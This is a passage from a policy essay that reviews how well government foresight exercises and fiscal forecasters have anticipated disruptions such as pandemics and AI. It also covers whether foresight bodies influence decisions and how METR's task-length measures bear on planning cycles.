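This is a keyword count, so it misses any topic that involves AI but uses other words, such as "robot" or "translation". The surveys also differ in length, so shares are easier to compare than counts. AI appeared in about 1.2 per cent of topics in 1987 and 5.3 per cent in 2025. Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with booms in AI research that began around 1980 and 2010. The count reached zero in 2010, two years before a neural network won a major image-recognition contest and set off the present boom. The people who chose the topics seem to have been most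 interested in AI after it had recently succeeded, so their interest was lowest just before the most important advances.

The topics have become much more ambitious. In 1987 they included a workstation that could do a secretary's job and a control system for aircraft. One topic in 2019 described a society in which AI was so widespread that 30 per cent of working-age people did not work. Experts gave it an importance score of 62, compared with 89 for robots that relieve labour shortages on farms. In the 2025 survey, general-purpose AI that matches or outperforms experts scored 79, measures for handling a "singularity" (the arrival of AI that surpasses people) scored 78, and using AI to create jobs and halve working hours scored 86.

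Japanese experts have named something close to transformative AI, but they don't treat it as the country's most urgent research problem. According to Koiwai, the five most important topics in the 2025 survey concern recycling materials in battery production, urban flooding, failing river embankments, protecting control systems from hackers, and weather forecasting.

### The Global Trends reports

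*Global Trends*, the US National Intelligence Council's series on the next 15 to 20 years, covers wars and governments as well as technology, which is harder than forecasting technology alone. The 2021 edition draws lessons from earlier editions and accepts that it too will fail to foresee some events.

The edition published in 2000 looked ahead to 2015, and Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* compared it with the world at the end of 2014. The edition correctly predicted that China would become a military power able to challenge American forces in Asia. It was also right that terrorism would shift from state-backed groups to loose international networks that used information technology, and that computer attacks on American infrastructure would become a serious concern.

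Global Trends 2015 suggested that terrorists would attack American diplomatic and military sites. Nine months after it was published, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The report also said that Iraq could develop a nuclear weapon by 2015, but the American-led forces that invaded in 2003 found no active programme. That invasion and the war in Afghanistan changed the region for the whole forecast period. David Gordon, one of the report's main authors, told Pavgi that an event that big changes the world, and that the aim had been to understand the slower trends underneath.

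Some of the forecasts were also too vague to be wrong. A statement that Iraq "could" build a weapon is true even if Iraq never tries. The authors expected Russia to struggle to adjust its ambitions to its reduced resources, and Gordon still considered this correct in 2014, months after Russia had seized Crimea. A reader in 2000 would have learned something about Russia's economy from this forecast, but little about whether to expect a war in Ukraine.

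*Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008, also had mixed results. It was broadly right that China and other rising powers would make the United States less dominant. But it judged that Korea was likely to be unified by 2025, at least as a confederation, and the two Koreas remain separate. *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Wirtz and George, 2022) attributes some of the edition's weaknesses to several analytical biases and finds that it neglected a critical factor, as American futures estimates usually do. More broadly, the paper argues that intelligence agencies and scholars have spent little time working out why some long-range estimates succeed and others fail, or why analysts overlook some important developments entirely.

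### Pandemics: named in detail, badly prepared for

*Global Trends 2025* did much better on disease. It described a new and highly infectious respiratory illness that would probably emerge where many people live close to animals, as in parts of China and South-East Asia. It named bird flu as a likely cause, but also mentioned the coronavirus behind SARS, which had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. A scenario in the January 2017 edition mentioned "the global pandemic of 2023", which reduced travel and trade. The scenario's date was not a forecast, but Covid-19, which emerged in late 2019, closely matched these descriptions.

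Planners also had good evidence of how likely a pandemic was. Four influenza pandemics occurred in the century or so before Covid-19, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. At that rate, roughly 4 per cent a year, the chance of at least one more in any 20 years was about 56 per cent (1 − 0.96^20), without counting other viruses. The odds of transformative AI are much harder to estimate this way, because the only comparable events are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

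Britain's government had put pandemic influenza among the gravest risks on its public risk register since 2008. The 2017 edition estimated that such a pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. A separate entry for new infectious diseases, which would include a new coronavirus, estimated up to 100 deaths. More than 200,000 people in Britain died with Covid-19, a toll within the range estimated for influenza but far above the estimate for new infectious diseases.

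*The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners wrote the official strategy in 2011 for influenza, which they assumed would spread too quickly to stop. They therefore concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths, and made little provision for mass testing, contact tracing or closing large parts of the economy. The report also found that the strategy was outdated and hard to adapt, and that ministers and officials largely abandoned it once the pandemic began.

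British officials had chances to discover the weaknesses in their pandemic planning. In 2016 they rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that they failed to act on many of the lessons, and that some work stopped when staff were moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Outside experts also misjudged how ready countries were. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for pandemic readiness.

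Japan's 2019 foresight survey had a more basic limitation, because it assumed there would be no world war, catastrophic disaster or major change in international conditions, according to NISTEP's *科学技術予測調査について* (2019). One topic was an ultra-light sensor that could quickly detect infections, even on an aircraft. In 2019 experts gave it an importance score of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. When NISTEP repeated the survey in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the score rose to 1.44 and the sensor became the sixth most important topic.

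Some countries did prepare well, mostly because a smaller crisis had recently frightened them rather than because of long-range foresight. In 2015, South Korea had 186 cases of MERS and 38 deaths. It then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, which helped it to test for Covid-19 on a large scale within weeks. AI may also cause smaller crises first, such as a sudden loss of jobs in one occupation, but planners can't count on one that is serious enough to persuade governments and small enough to survive easily.

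### Finland's lists and Britain's productivity forecasts

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future published lists of 100 radical technologies in 2013 and 2018. The futures researchers Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi led the work on both lists and assessed how each technology might affect 20 areas of society, such as transport and health care. This approach keeps a promising but immature technology in view, whereas a Delphi survey may give it a median date far in the future.

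A list of 100 technologies is bound to contain some successes, so their number is weak evidence of foresight. Better evidence would be that the highest-ranked technologies had advanced much further than the lowest-ranked ones. Even then, progress can be hard to score. Self-driving cars were on the 2013 list. Companies now run driverless taxis in several American and Chinese cities, but nearly all cars still have a driver, so assessors might disagree about whether the forecast was right, partly right or premature.

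Fiscal forecasters have to put a number on every year, so they can't predict a break in a trend without saying when it will happen. When the OBR began forecasting in 2010, the financial crisis had already ended the old trend in British productivity, but the OBR still expected growth in output per hour to return to about 2 per cent a year, close to the rate before the crisis. Growth instead averaged well below 1 per cent. The OBR made a large cut to its productivity forecast in 2017 and another in November 2025. It had discussed the risk that growth would stay weak, but its central forecast took years to reflect the break.

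The same could happen in the other direction. If AI raised British productivity growth sharply in 2029, forecasters would at first see only one or two good years, in data that officials often revise. They have been wrong about recoveries before, so they would have good reason to wait before raising their forecasts. A baseline designed not to overreact to a few years of data will be slow to reflect any real break in the trend.

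A forecast can also look accurate by luck. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares estimates of government borrowing in 2024-25, which turned out to be £152 billion. The central scenario of July 2020, made almost five years ahead, was £36 billion too low. The forecast of March 2024, made one year ahead, was £65 billion too low. The older estimate was closer only because two much larger errors nearly cancelled out. Spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and revenue £180 billion higher, largely because of unexpected inflation.

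### Scoring the cases

| Disruption | Named? | Dated? | Prepared for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services (Japan, from 1971) | Yes | Sometimes closely | Partly, though ISDN lost to the internet |
| Cloning from body cells (Japan, from 1971) | Yes | Well in 1971, badly in 1997 | No; Japan's cloning law came in 2000 |
| Terrorism by loose networks (*Global Trends*, 2000) | Yes, but not the 2001 attacks | No | No |
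| Covid-19 (*Global Trends*, 2008; British risk register) | Yes, but Britain expected influenza | No | Badly in Britain |
| Self-driving cars (Finland, 2013) | Yes | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Weak productivity growth (OBR, from 2010) | As a risk, after it began | No | No |
| Present AI boom (Japan, from 1987) | Yes, but not in the 2010 survey | No | Too early to judge |

Planners clearly did best at naming disruptions, but the table overstates their success. It includes only disruptions that happened and that somebody has since studied. It also counts a single line in a list of 1,000 topics the same as a detailed description of a respiratory pandemic. A minister in 1987 could not have known that the 13 topics about AI deserved more attention than others among the remaining 1,058.

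### What reviews of old forecasts conclude

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found very little evidence that could settle whether people are good at forecasting ten or more years ahead. Forecasts were often too vague to judge, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Even when a forecast was clear, the information needed to check it could be hard to find. Few studies compared forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, so it is hard to tell whether a correct forecast required any skill. Many forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate.

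The Japanese surveys are unusually good by these standards because their questions are precise and assessors later check the answers. But the assessors have no simple baseline to compare with the 70 per cent. A forecast that everything researchers were already working on would partly succeed within 20 years might have scored about as well. The *Global Trends* reports are even harder to score because so many of their statements are only about what could happen.

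In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Their list is one of the few long-range forecasts that can be scored reasonably well. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of judges to check it. The judges thought that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but that about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate in these fields to steady, long-lasting improvements in cost and performance. This gives some support to extrapolating AI's abilities from trends in computing power.

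Reviewers also disagree about the record of individual futurists. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reviewed predictions by three science fiction writers, among them Isaac Asimov, and saw no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, reviewed a different group of well-known futurists and found that most were usually wrong. The two also scored vague predictions differently. So few forecasts can be scored clearly that the choice of futurists and scoring method can determine the result.

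### Missed disruptions and false alarms

People who expect transformative AI sometimes point out that officials have repeatedly missed disruptions. This is a good argument against trusting a baseline that includes none, but it doesn't show that any particular warning is right.

Planners who miss most disruptions may still have been right to ignore most warnings. In an invented example, outside experts issue 50 serious warnings over 30 years, and five major disruptions occur. The experts had warned of four of them, while official planners had allowed for only one. The planners missed 80 per cent of the disruptions, but only 4 of the 50 warnings, or 8 per cent, came true, so a government that acted on every warning would have been wrong far more often than right. Nobody knows the real figures, partly because people remember the disruptions and forget the warnings that came to nothing.

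AI has its own history of false alarms. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In 1976 the American government feared an influenza pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

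Neither Simon's mistake nor the planners' misses are more than weak evidence about whether today's forecasts are right. In 1965 computers could barely play a respectable game of chess, and Simon was reasoning from a few early programs. Forecasters now have systems that do long professional tasks and solve famous problems in mathematics, and recent forecasts have underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have exaggerated them. A planner should judge the warning on that evidence and on how far these abilities translate into economic change, the question on which forecasters have the least evidence.

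### What the record implies for the five views

Japan's record gives gradualists some support, because most forecast topics had been only partly realized after 20 years. New technologies usually arrive in pieces, so a planner who assumed this would often have been right. But the record doesn't justify confidence that a break won't come. Japan's experts were off by 18 years on cloning just as it happened, and Britain's forecasters took years to accept a change in productivity that had already occurred. A watchdog that keeps a gradual baseline should therefore also say what evidence would persuade it that the trend had changed.

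For governments that set targets, the main danger is backing the wrong technology. Japan's experts correctly predicted online services but were wrong about ISDN. Similarly, the planners of the fifth-generation computer project had the right goal but chose the wrong method. In 2010, a government that took its targets from the latest Delphi survey would have had no explicit AI target.

Foresight units can fairly claim that naming a possible disruption is valuable, since nobody can prepare for something they haven't thought of. But even a good scenario can lead officials to prepare too narrowly. Before the pandemic, British officials planned for the details of one disease instead of asking which measures would help against several. The same could happen with AI. A department that prepared only for the uncontrolled AI in the British government's Take-Off scenario could be unready for one that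 obeys its owners perfectly and puts millions of people out of work.

The fourth group is right that a government shouldn't wait for a reliable date, because planners have rarely had one. Pandemic planners had better probability estimates than AI forecasters do, and Britain still did too little. But the British example also shows the danger of choosing a single version of AGI as the main planning scenario. The pandemic warning was accurate, yet even a much larger stockpile of influenza drugs would have done nothing against Covid-19.

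Robust planning suits this record best because it requires planners to identify a disruption but not to predict when it will happen. A large system for testing and tracing would have helped against influenza, SARS or a new coronavirus. However, none of these cases directly tests a robust plan, and planners can still leave out the future that matters, as the organisers of Japan's survey did in 2019 when they excluded catastrophes. Planners preparing for transformative AI could begin by checking whether their assumptions already rule it out.

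## Does foresight change what governments decide?

On 15 June 2026 the Government Office for Science published its Take-Off scenario, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser, hoped that departments would use all five scenarios as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning. On 7 July the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published projections to 2075-76 that include no scenario like Take-Off. Its closest scenario has wages falling to half their present share of national income while the economy grows no faster.

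### Why the two documents differ

A 2011 law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to examine whether the public finances are sustainable, while the Government Office for Science aims to stretch policymakers' thinking. The two bodies also seem to have worked separately. In its foreword, the OBR thanks 12 public bodies by name, but not the Government Office for Science or its two partners on the AI scenarios, the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department. It does thank the Treasury, whose officials had joined workshops for the AI scenarios.

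Timing explains little of the gap. The OBR had hardly any time to add a scenario published on 15 June before it sent the Treasury its final text on 3 July. But the first edition of the AI scenarios had been public since April 2025 and already included a system that might be fully general.

The OBR's unchanged-policy rule doesn't explain much either, because it covers what British ministers do, and they don't decide how capable AI becomes. The AI scenarios also leave out new British policy.

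The OBR also makes exceptions to the rule. By law, most personal tax thresholds rise with inflation, but the baseline assumes they rise with earnings. Otherwise a full-time worker on the minimum wage would start paying the 40 per cent rate of income tax in the late 2060s. The OBR publishes the inflation version as a separate scenario. It could also publish a separate scenario for transformative AI, which is too strange for the baseline but still worth calculating.

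A better reason is that the OBR needs numbers it can defend. It takes its productivity scenarios from past eras of British growth, and machines did not do most of the thinking in any of them. David Miles, one of the OBR's senior forecasters, explained the choice to peers in July. He called the assumed effect of AI "meaningful but definitely not transformational" (Lords Economic Affairs Committee, *OBR*, 2026). Miles thinks the OBR can only offer a central projection and a significant upside, because eminent economists such as Acemoglu and Aghion disagree so widely about AI. He concedes that the upside may prove too pessimistic.

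This justifies keeping transformative AI out of the baseline, but not leaving it out altogether, because the OBR doesn't require its scenarios to be likely. Tom Josephs, Miles's colleague, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that a scenario with a major economic shock about every ten years was more plausible than the baseline, which assumes 50 years of smooth growth. Miles also argued that it would be wrong to gamble with future generations' finances by hoping for an AI boom. That is a good reason not to rely on a boom, but AI could also make the public finances worse, and concern for future generations is a reason to calculate by how much. In a note to its wage scenario, the OBR mentions that Korinek and Lockwood consider a larger fall than it does.

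The Government Office for Science shares responsibility for the gap, because its scenarios stop where the fiscal projections start and give few figures a forecaster could use. The gap could last for some time. The OBR makes long-term projections every other year and studies particular risks in the years between. When the committee asked what it might study in 2027, Josephs named climate adaptation and education spending, though the OBR was open to other ideas.

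Australia has given AI a more prominent place. The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), which looks ahead to 2066, devotes its 30-page first chapter to "The artificial intelligence (AI) revolution", before the chapters on energy and ageing, the usual subjects of such reports. A finance ministry has more freedom to do this than an independent watchdog, since it advises ministers as well as projecting the budget. Even so, the AI chapter is in a part of the report on "major transitions", separate from the parts on the economy and the budget.

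### The British Treasury's duty to respond

A scenario in a fiscal report matters more if someone has to respond to it. In Britain, the Treasury must respond to the OBR's reports on fiscal risks, so it is possible to look for decisions that followed from them.

The clearest example is a UK tax on electric cars. Their drivers pay no fuel duty, so the government loses revenue as electric cars replace petrol ones. The OBR described this loss as the largest part of the fiscal cost of reaching net zero emissions. In November 2025 the government announced a per-mile charge on electric cars. The *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) presents the charge as an answer to the long-term decline in fuel duty and quotes the OBR's description of the problem.

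The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) probably deserves only part of the credit. The Chancellor needed money in that budget anyway, and the Treasury's own officials had warned about fuel duty in 2021. The response was also slow and partial. The OBR analysed the loss of fuel duty in detail in 2021, but drivers won't start paying the charge until 2028, and the OBR expects it to replace only about a quarter of the lost revenue.

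Fuel duty was also an unusually easy case. The loss followed from a target the government had already set, officials could count it in pounds each year, and the remedy raised money. None of this is true of an AI-driven fall in wages, which could also cost far more. In the OBR's scenario it costs 3.8 per cent of GDP, while the move to net zero reduces tax revenue by 1.1 per cent of GDP over the same period.

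A government with a duty to respond can also just list things it was already doing. The UK government's response included its third review of the state pension age, which a 2014 law required. Governments have done much less about the OBR's main warning, which concerns debt. Josephs told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that every government since the pandemic had planned to cut borrowing to about 2 per cent of GDP within five years, but that borrowing had stayed at around 5 per cent. One peer asked whether any government had dealt with a debt problem on this scale before a crisis forced it to. Josephs's best example was Britain after 1945, when debt fell mainly because of fast growth, low interest rates and lower defence spending, none of which was a response to a long-term projection.

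### Wales

The Welsh commissioner for future generations can make a public body explain its decisions but can't block them. The courts have done little to enforce the Well-being of Future Generations Act. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, because the duties in the Act were too general.

The decision most often credited to the commissioner also came in 2019, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The planning inspector had recommended building it, but Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, had told the public inquiry that the road did not fit the Act. Drakeford cited the cost and the environmental damage. Environmental groups had opposed the road for many years, and the Welsh government was short of money, so he might have cancelled it without the commissioner.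 But Howe had given opponents a legal argument about future generations to use alongside the usual ones about wildlife and traffic.

A second case is closer to the problems AI might cause. Howe called for a trial of basic income, a regular, unconditional payment often proposed as a remedy for automation. In 2022 the Welsh government began paying £1,600 a month before tax to more than 600 young people leaving care. Drakeford had long been interested in the idea, so it is again hard to tell who persuaded whom. The trial also tested help for a small and vulnerable group, so we can learn little from its results about how to support office workers whose jobs have disappeared.

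Advanced AI is not among the commissioner's main priorities. Derek Walker, who succeeded Howe, set out five missions in 2023: putting the Act into practice, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy. AI could affect all five, but the commissioner has a small staff and has to choose which warnings to press. Public bodies are therefore unlikely to feel much pressure from him to plan for AGI.

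### Finland

Finland's Committee for the Future has paid far more attention to technology. In 2021 it questioned characters generated by GPT-3, an early large language model, about the United Nations' development goals. That session and the committee's later technology studies have let members of parliament discuss advanced AI regularly for longer than most of their counterparts abroad.

The committee has little power to turn these discussions into policy, and it does not normally handle bills or budgets. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, who studied it in 2020, saw value in the dialogue it creates between parliament and government but found little sign of direct influence on legislation. The committee's distance from legislation helps explain both findings, since it makes cooperation between rival parties easier but also lets ministers ignore what the committee writes.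 Finland's first national AI programme, in 2017, came from the economy minister rather than the committee.

It is also unclear whether the Finnish prime minister's foresight unit has changed how ministries work, according to SGI. Meetings between innovation units and ministries were sporadic, and the government had cut a research programme that served the cabinet directly. Yet SGI gave Finland 9 out of 10 for foresight and innovation, the highest score of any country, shared only with Denmark. A country can evidently score very well without much evidence that anyone acts on its foresight.

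### Singapore

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures works inside the Prime Minister's Office, though it has no legal power to make ministries respond to its work. It was founded in 2009 and continues the scenario planning that began in the defence ministry. It trains civil servants, so officials in other ministries know its methods before they receive its work.

The best-known decision connected with this system predates the centre. In 1997 officials wrote two national scenarios. In "Hotel Singapore", citizens treated the country as a convenient place to stay until they found somewhere better. In "A Home Divided", society split into rival groups. The government set up a committee, Singapore 21, to consider how to strengthen people's attachment to the country. Officials involved in scenario planning credit the scenarios with influencing this work. That is plausible because the committee's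 subject closely matched the scenarios, but ministers were already worried about emigration and national identity.

In its public material, the centre treats AI as one of many forces that could change Singapore. The government keeps most of its scenario work private, so outsiders can't tell whether ministers have discussed anything like Take-Off. Other parts of government led the national AI strategies of 2019 and 2023, and any role the centre had in them is not public. Secrecy may help officials be frank with ministers, but it also means that Singapore, which has perhaps the strongest reputation for foresight of any country, offers very little evidence that outsiders can check.

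### How foresight bodies end

Israel gave its foresight body more power over legislation than any of these. In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commissioner could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills in many fields, though not defence or foreign affairs. Committees had to allow reasonable time to prepare that opinion, so the commissioner could in effect delay a bill. This mattered most when ministers had a deadline, as with a budget.

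Shoham later credited the commission with changes to several laws, but when his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor. In 2010 it repealed the law that had created the commission. Members complained about the cost, and some felt that the commission interfered too much in their work. The commission closed too early to have a record on modern AI.

In the United States, the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, had no such power. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) closed it in August 2025, accusing it of neglecting its purpose and breaking professional standards to serve a partisan agenda. ODNI also said the group's draft of the 2025 report "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

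Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda and warned that the country could be less prepared without it.

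The government's fact sheet doesn't settle this dispute, because it includes no quotations from the draft and doesn't identify any standard that its writers broke. Outsiders therefore can't check the most serious charge. Cost doesn't seem to have been the main reason, because ODNI gave a figure for the savings from four other units it was cutting or merging but none for this one. The complaint about the President's priorities is also a strange one to make about a forecast, since a report on the next 20 years is most useful to a president when it shows that a priority may be mistaken. In the same fact sheet, ODNI told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term gaps instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

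The group's timetable made it particularly vulnerable. Staff prepared each edition under one president and usually published it in the first months of the next presidency, so a new administration could easily see it as its predecessor's work. Straight Arrow News points out that a future government would need time to hire a new team and gather the data again, which makes the closure hard to reverse.

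Other foresight bodies have ended more quietly. In 2018, Sweden set up Komet, a committee on technological innovation and ethics, to help the government identify policy problems that new technology might cause. According to SGI, it stopped work in 2022, when the government changed.

A foresight body's survival may depend more on whom it threatens than on how much power it has. Israel's commission could delay bills, which got in the way of the politicians who could abolish it, and it lasted five years. The American group had no power but closed anyway. It reported to a director who served a president with opposite views. Finland's committee, which can't delay bills, has lasted 33 years. It consists of members of parliament from all the main parties, who would have to abolish a body of their own. The Welsh office has more authority than the Finnish committee and has survived for a decade.

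### Why long-term advice is easy to ignore

Short electoral terms are the most familiar explanation for why governments don't act on foresight. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that the tightening needed to hold British debt down would rise from 3.8 to 8 per cent of GDP if the government waited until the early 2050s. But the government that acts first takes the blame, and a later one gets the benefit. Miles told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that an opposition party will always promise voters that the pain is unnecessary. Singapore fits this explanation because the same party has governed it since 1959, so ministers can expect to be in office when their long-term decisions produce benefits.

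Yet elected governments do make some long-term commitments. Britain has put net zero by 2050 into law and has announced rises in the state pension age more than a decade ahead. Politicians find it easier to commit their successors than to impose costs now. A tax law that took effect only once a specified AI trigger was met would have the same appeal, because it would cost today's voters almost nothing until then.

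The lack of a link to budgets explains more of the British case. The Government Office for Science asks departments to test their policies, but no department needs a good result to get its money. Budget rules also direct attention to the next few years. IPPR's *OBR fiscal risks report* criticises Britain's fiscal rules for rewarding short-term headroom and penalising investment that would ease pressures later. The government has decided to shorten the horizon of those rules from the fifth year of the forecast to the third. It had a sensible reason, since a target that was always five years away let governments keep putting off difficult choices, but the change makes the budget even less likely to reflect something that might happen in 2040.

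Denmark offers some support for a closer link. Its finance ministry leads strategic planning itself, usually about ten years ahead, and its plans include several scenarios for the economy. SGI reports that Denmark is one of the few countries whose policy meets the test of long-term fiscal sustainability. This may have other causes, such as broad agreement between Danish parties on budget rules. Ten years is also a short horizon for this purpose, and the plans mainly concern ageing, which is much easier to project than AI.

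The British Treasury could ask departments to show how their largest spending requests would perform in two of the AI scenarios. A department that wanted to build offices for thousands more staff would have to explain what would happen to the plan if AI did the work of those staff. But tying funding to the scenarios could distort them. Departments might argue for whichever future made their own projects look best, and officials might remove the Take-Off scenario to avoid a quarrel with the Treasury.

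Political exposure explains why foresight bodies close better than it explains why governments ignore them. It can also make the remaining bodies timid, because staff who have seen another unit close may avoid subjects that annoy ministers. AI is becoming such a subject. A scenario in which a few American companies and their government control the world's most powerful technology is awkward for any ally of the United States. The Government Office for Science published such a scenario, protected by a notice that it is not government policy.

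Long-term reports can also fail because too few people read them. The Lords Economic Affairs Committee held its July session partly to give the OBR's report more publicity, and Josephs said the OBR was looking for other ways to raise its profile. If the official forecaster has trouble getting attention for a report on the national debt, a foresight unit will probably have more trouble getting it for its scenarios.

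### Changing how officials think

People who work in foresight often reply that scenarios change what officials notice and are willing to discuss, so looking for changed decisions is the wrong test. An official who has spent a day working through the Take-Off scenario may later ask why a 20-year contract assumes that people will do all the work. The contract might then change without anyone recording that the question came from a workshop two years earlier.

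The usual example of successful foresight comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, its planners described a future in which oil producers forced up prices. When prices jumped in 1973, Shell's managers are said to have understood the change faster than their rivals. Much of that account comes from the planners themselves, who stood to benefit from it, and one company's success can't show how often such exercises fail.

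The reply is plausible, but it lets a foresight unit take credit when a decision changes and say that thinking has changed when no decision does. British AI policy shows how easy it is to give scenarios too much credit. Officials wrote the first set for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when the government also launched what is now the AI Security Institute. But the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April, before the work for the summit. Ministers were already worried about advanced AI, and that worry probably led to both the scenarios and the institute.

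The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its AI scenarios widely and keep asking for them. This is evidence that officials find the scenarios useful, but a department can use them without changing its plans. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six exercises that the office recommends. They include finding out where a plan fails in each scenario and deciding what to measure to tell which scenario is emerging. The office also suggests choosing a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. If departments recorded each plan before and after these exercises, others could see whether it had changed.

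A government could test this effect with a randomized trial. If 40 policy teams wanted help with the AI scenarios and the foresight staff could see only 20 this year, the staff could choose the 20 by lottery and help the rest a year later. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had taken part would then check all 40 plans for explicit assumptions about AI, evidence that would prove those assumptions wrong, and a response. If the two groups' plans were much the same, it would be harder to believe that scenarios change how officials think. If the first group's plans were clearly better, foresight units would have stronger evidence than their own testimony when a finance ministry was deciding whether to keep them.

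## Can plans be revised as fast as AI changes?

A department that rewrites its plans after working through the AI scenarios may soon have to do it again. Most long-term public documents are updated every two to seven years. That is often enough for subjects that change slowly, such as population, but AI can change a great deal in two years.

### Planning cycles and the pace of AI

The European Union sets its budget for seven years at a time. Ursula von der Leyen criticised the results in a May 2025 speech to the EU's budget conference, published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. The EU had allocated 90 per cent of its current budget from the start, following a design from 2019 and 2020, and its flexible funds came to less than 4 per cent. She gave AI as an example of what the designers could not have known. They had expected it to approach human reasoning around 2050, and she now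 expected this in 2026. The expected wait had fallen from about 30 years to one within a single budget cycle, though she didn't claim that anyone had written the 2050 date into the budget.

The next budget may have the same problem. It would run from 2028 to 2034 and total about €2 trillion (Liboreiro, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen's new €2 trillion EU budget*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised more flexibility and more "capacity to respond" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. But the Commission proposed the budget in July 2025, and Newsday reported that the European Parliament would be working on it into 2027. Its basic design will be nine years old by the last year it covers.

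Drafting can take longer than the time between one version and the next. British officials built their first AI scenarios for a summit in November 2023 but published them only in April 2025, 17 months later, so departments that relied on the published version started with work that was already well over a year old. The Government Office for Science replaced the scenarios in June 2026, 14 months after publication.

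METR's measure of task length gives a rough idea of how much AI changes over such periods. The British office's figures, about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, work out as follows:

- 12 hours ÷ 4 minutes = 180
- 180 ≈ 2^7.5, or about 7.5 doublings
- 23 months ÷ 7.5 ≈ one doubling every three months

The table shows how much longer tasks would become in one planning cycle at that pace and at the seven-month pace METR found earlier.

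| Document | Time between editions | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI scenarios | 14 months | 4 times | 25 times |
| British long-term fiscal projections | 2 years | 11 times | 256 times |
| China's five-year plans; Japan's Delphi surveys | 5 years | 380 times | 1 million times |
| EU budget | 7 years | 4,100 times | 270 million times |

The larger numbers are not realistic as forecasts. A million times 12 hours is about 6,000 years of full-time work, and no one could test an AI system on a task that long. The figures in the seven-month column are less absurd but still alarming for planners. At that pace, an EU budget that began when AI could do 12-hour tasks would end when it could do tasks that take a person about 25 working years.

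### What task length does and doesn't measure

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, partly because the test contains few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

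The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete is more certain than the length itself. Since March 2024, the length had doubled every 3.6 months if the true figure for February was 5.3 hours, and every 2.3 months if it was 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for errors in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

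However, some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The British figures start at 4 minutes, so nearly three of the 7.5 doublings fall within this easier range, and "180 times" overstates the improvement.

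The best models have improved since February, but planners have no reliable newer figure to show by how much. In May 2026 METR added an early estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By November, METR was reporting that the abilities most useful in AI research were also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

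Even an exact time horizon would leave out much of what planners need to know. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long an AI system can work alone. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knows it might finish the same task much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most office work. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

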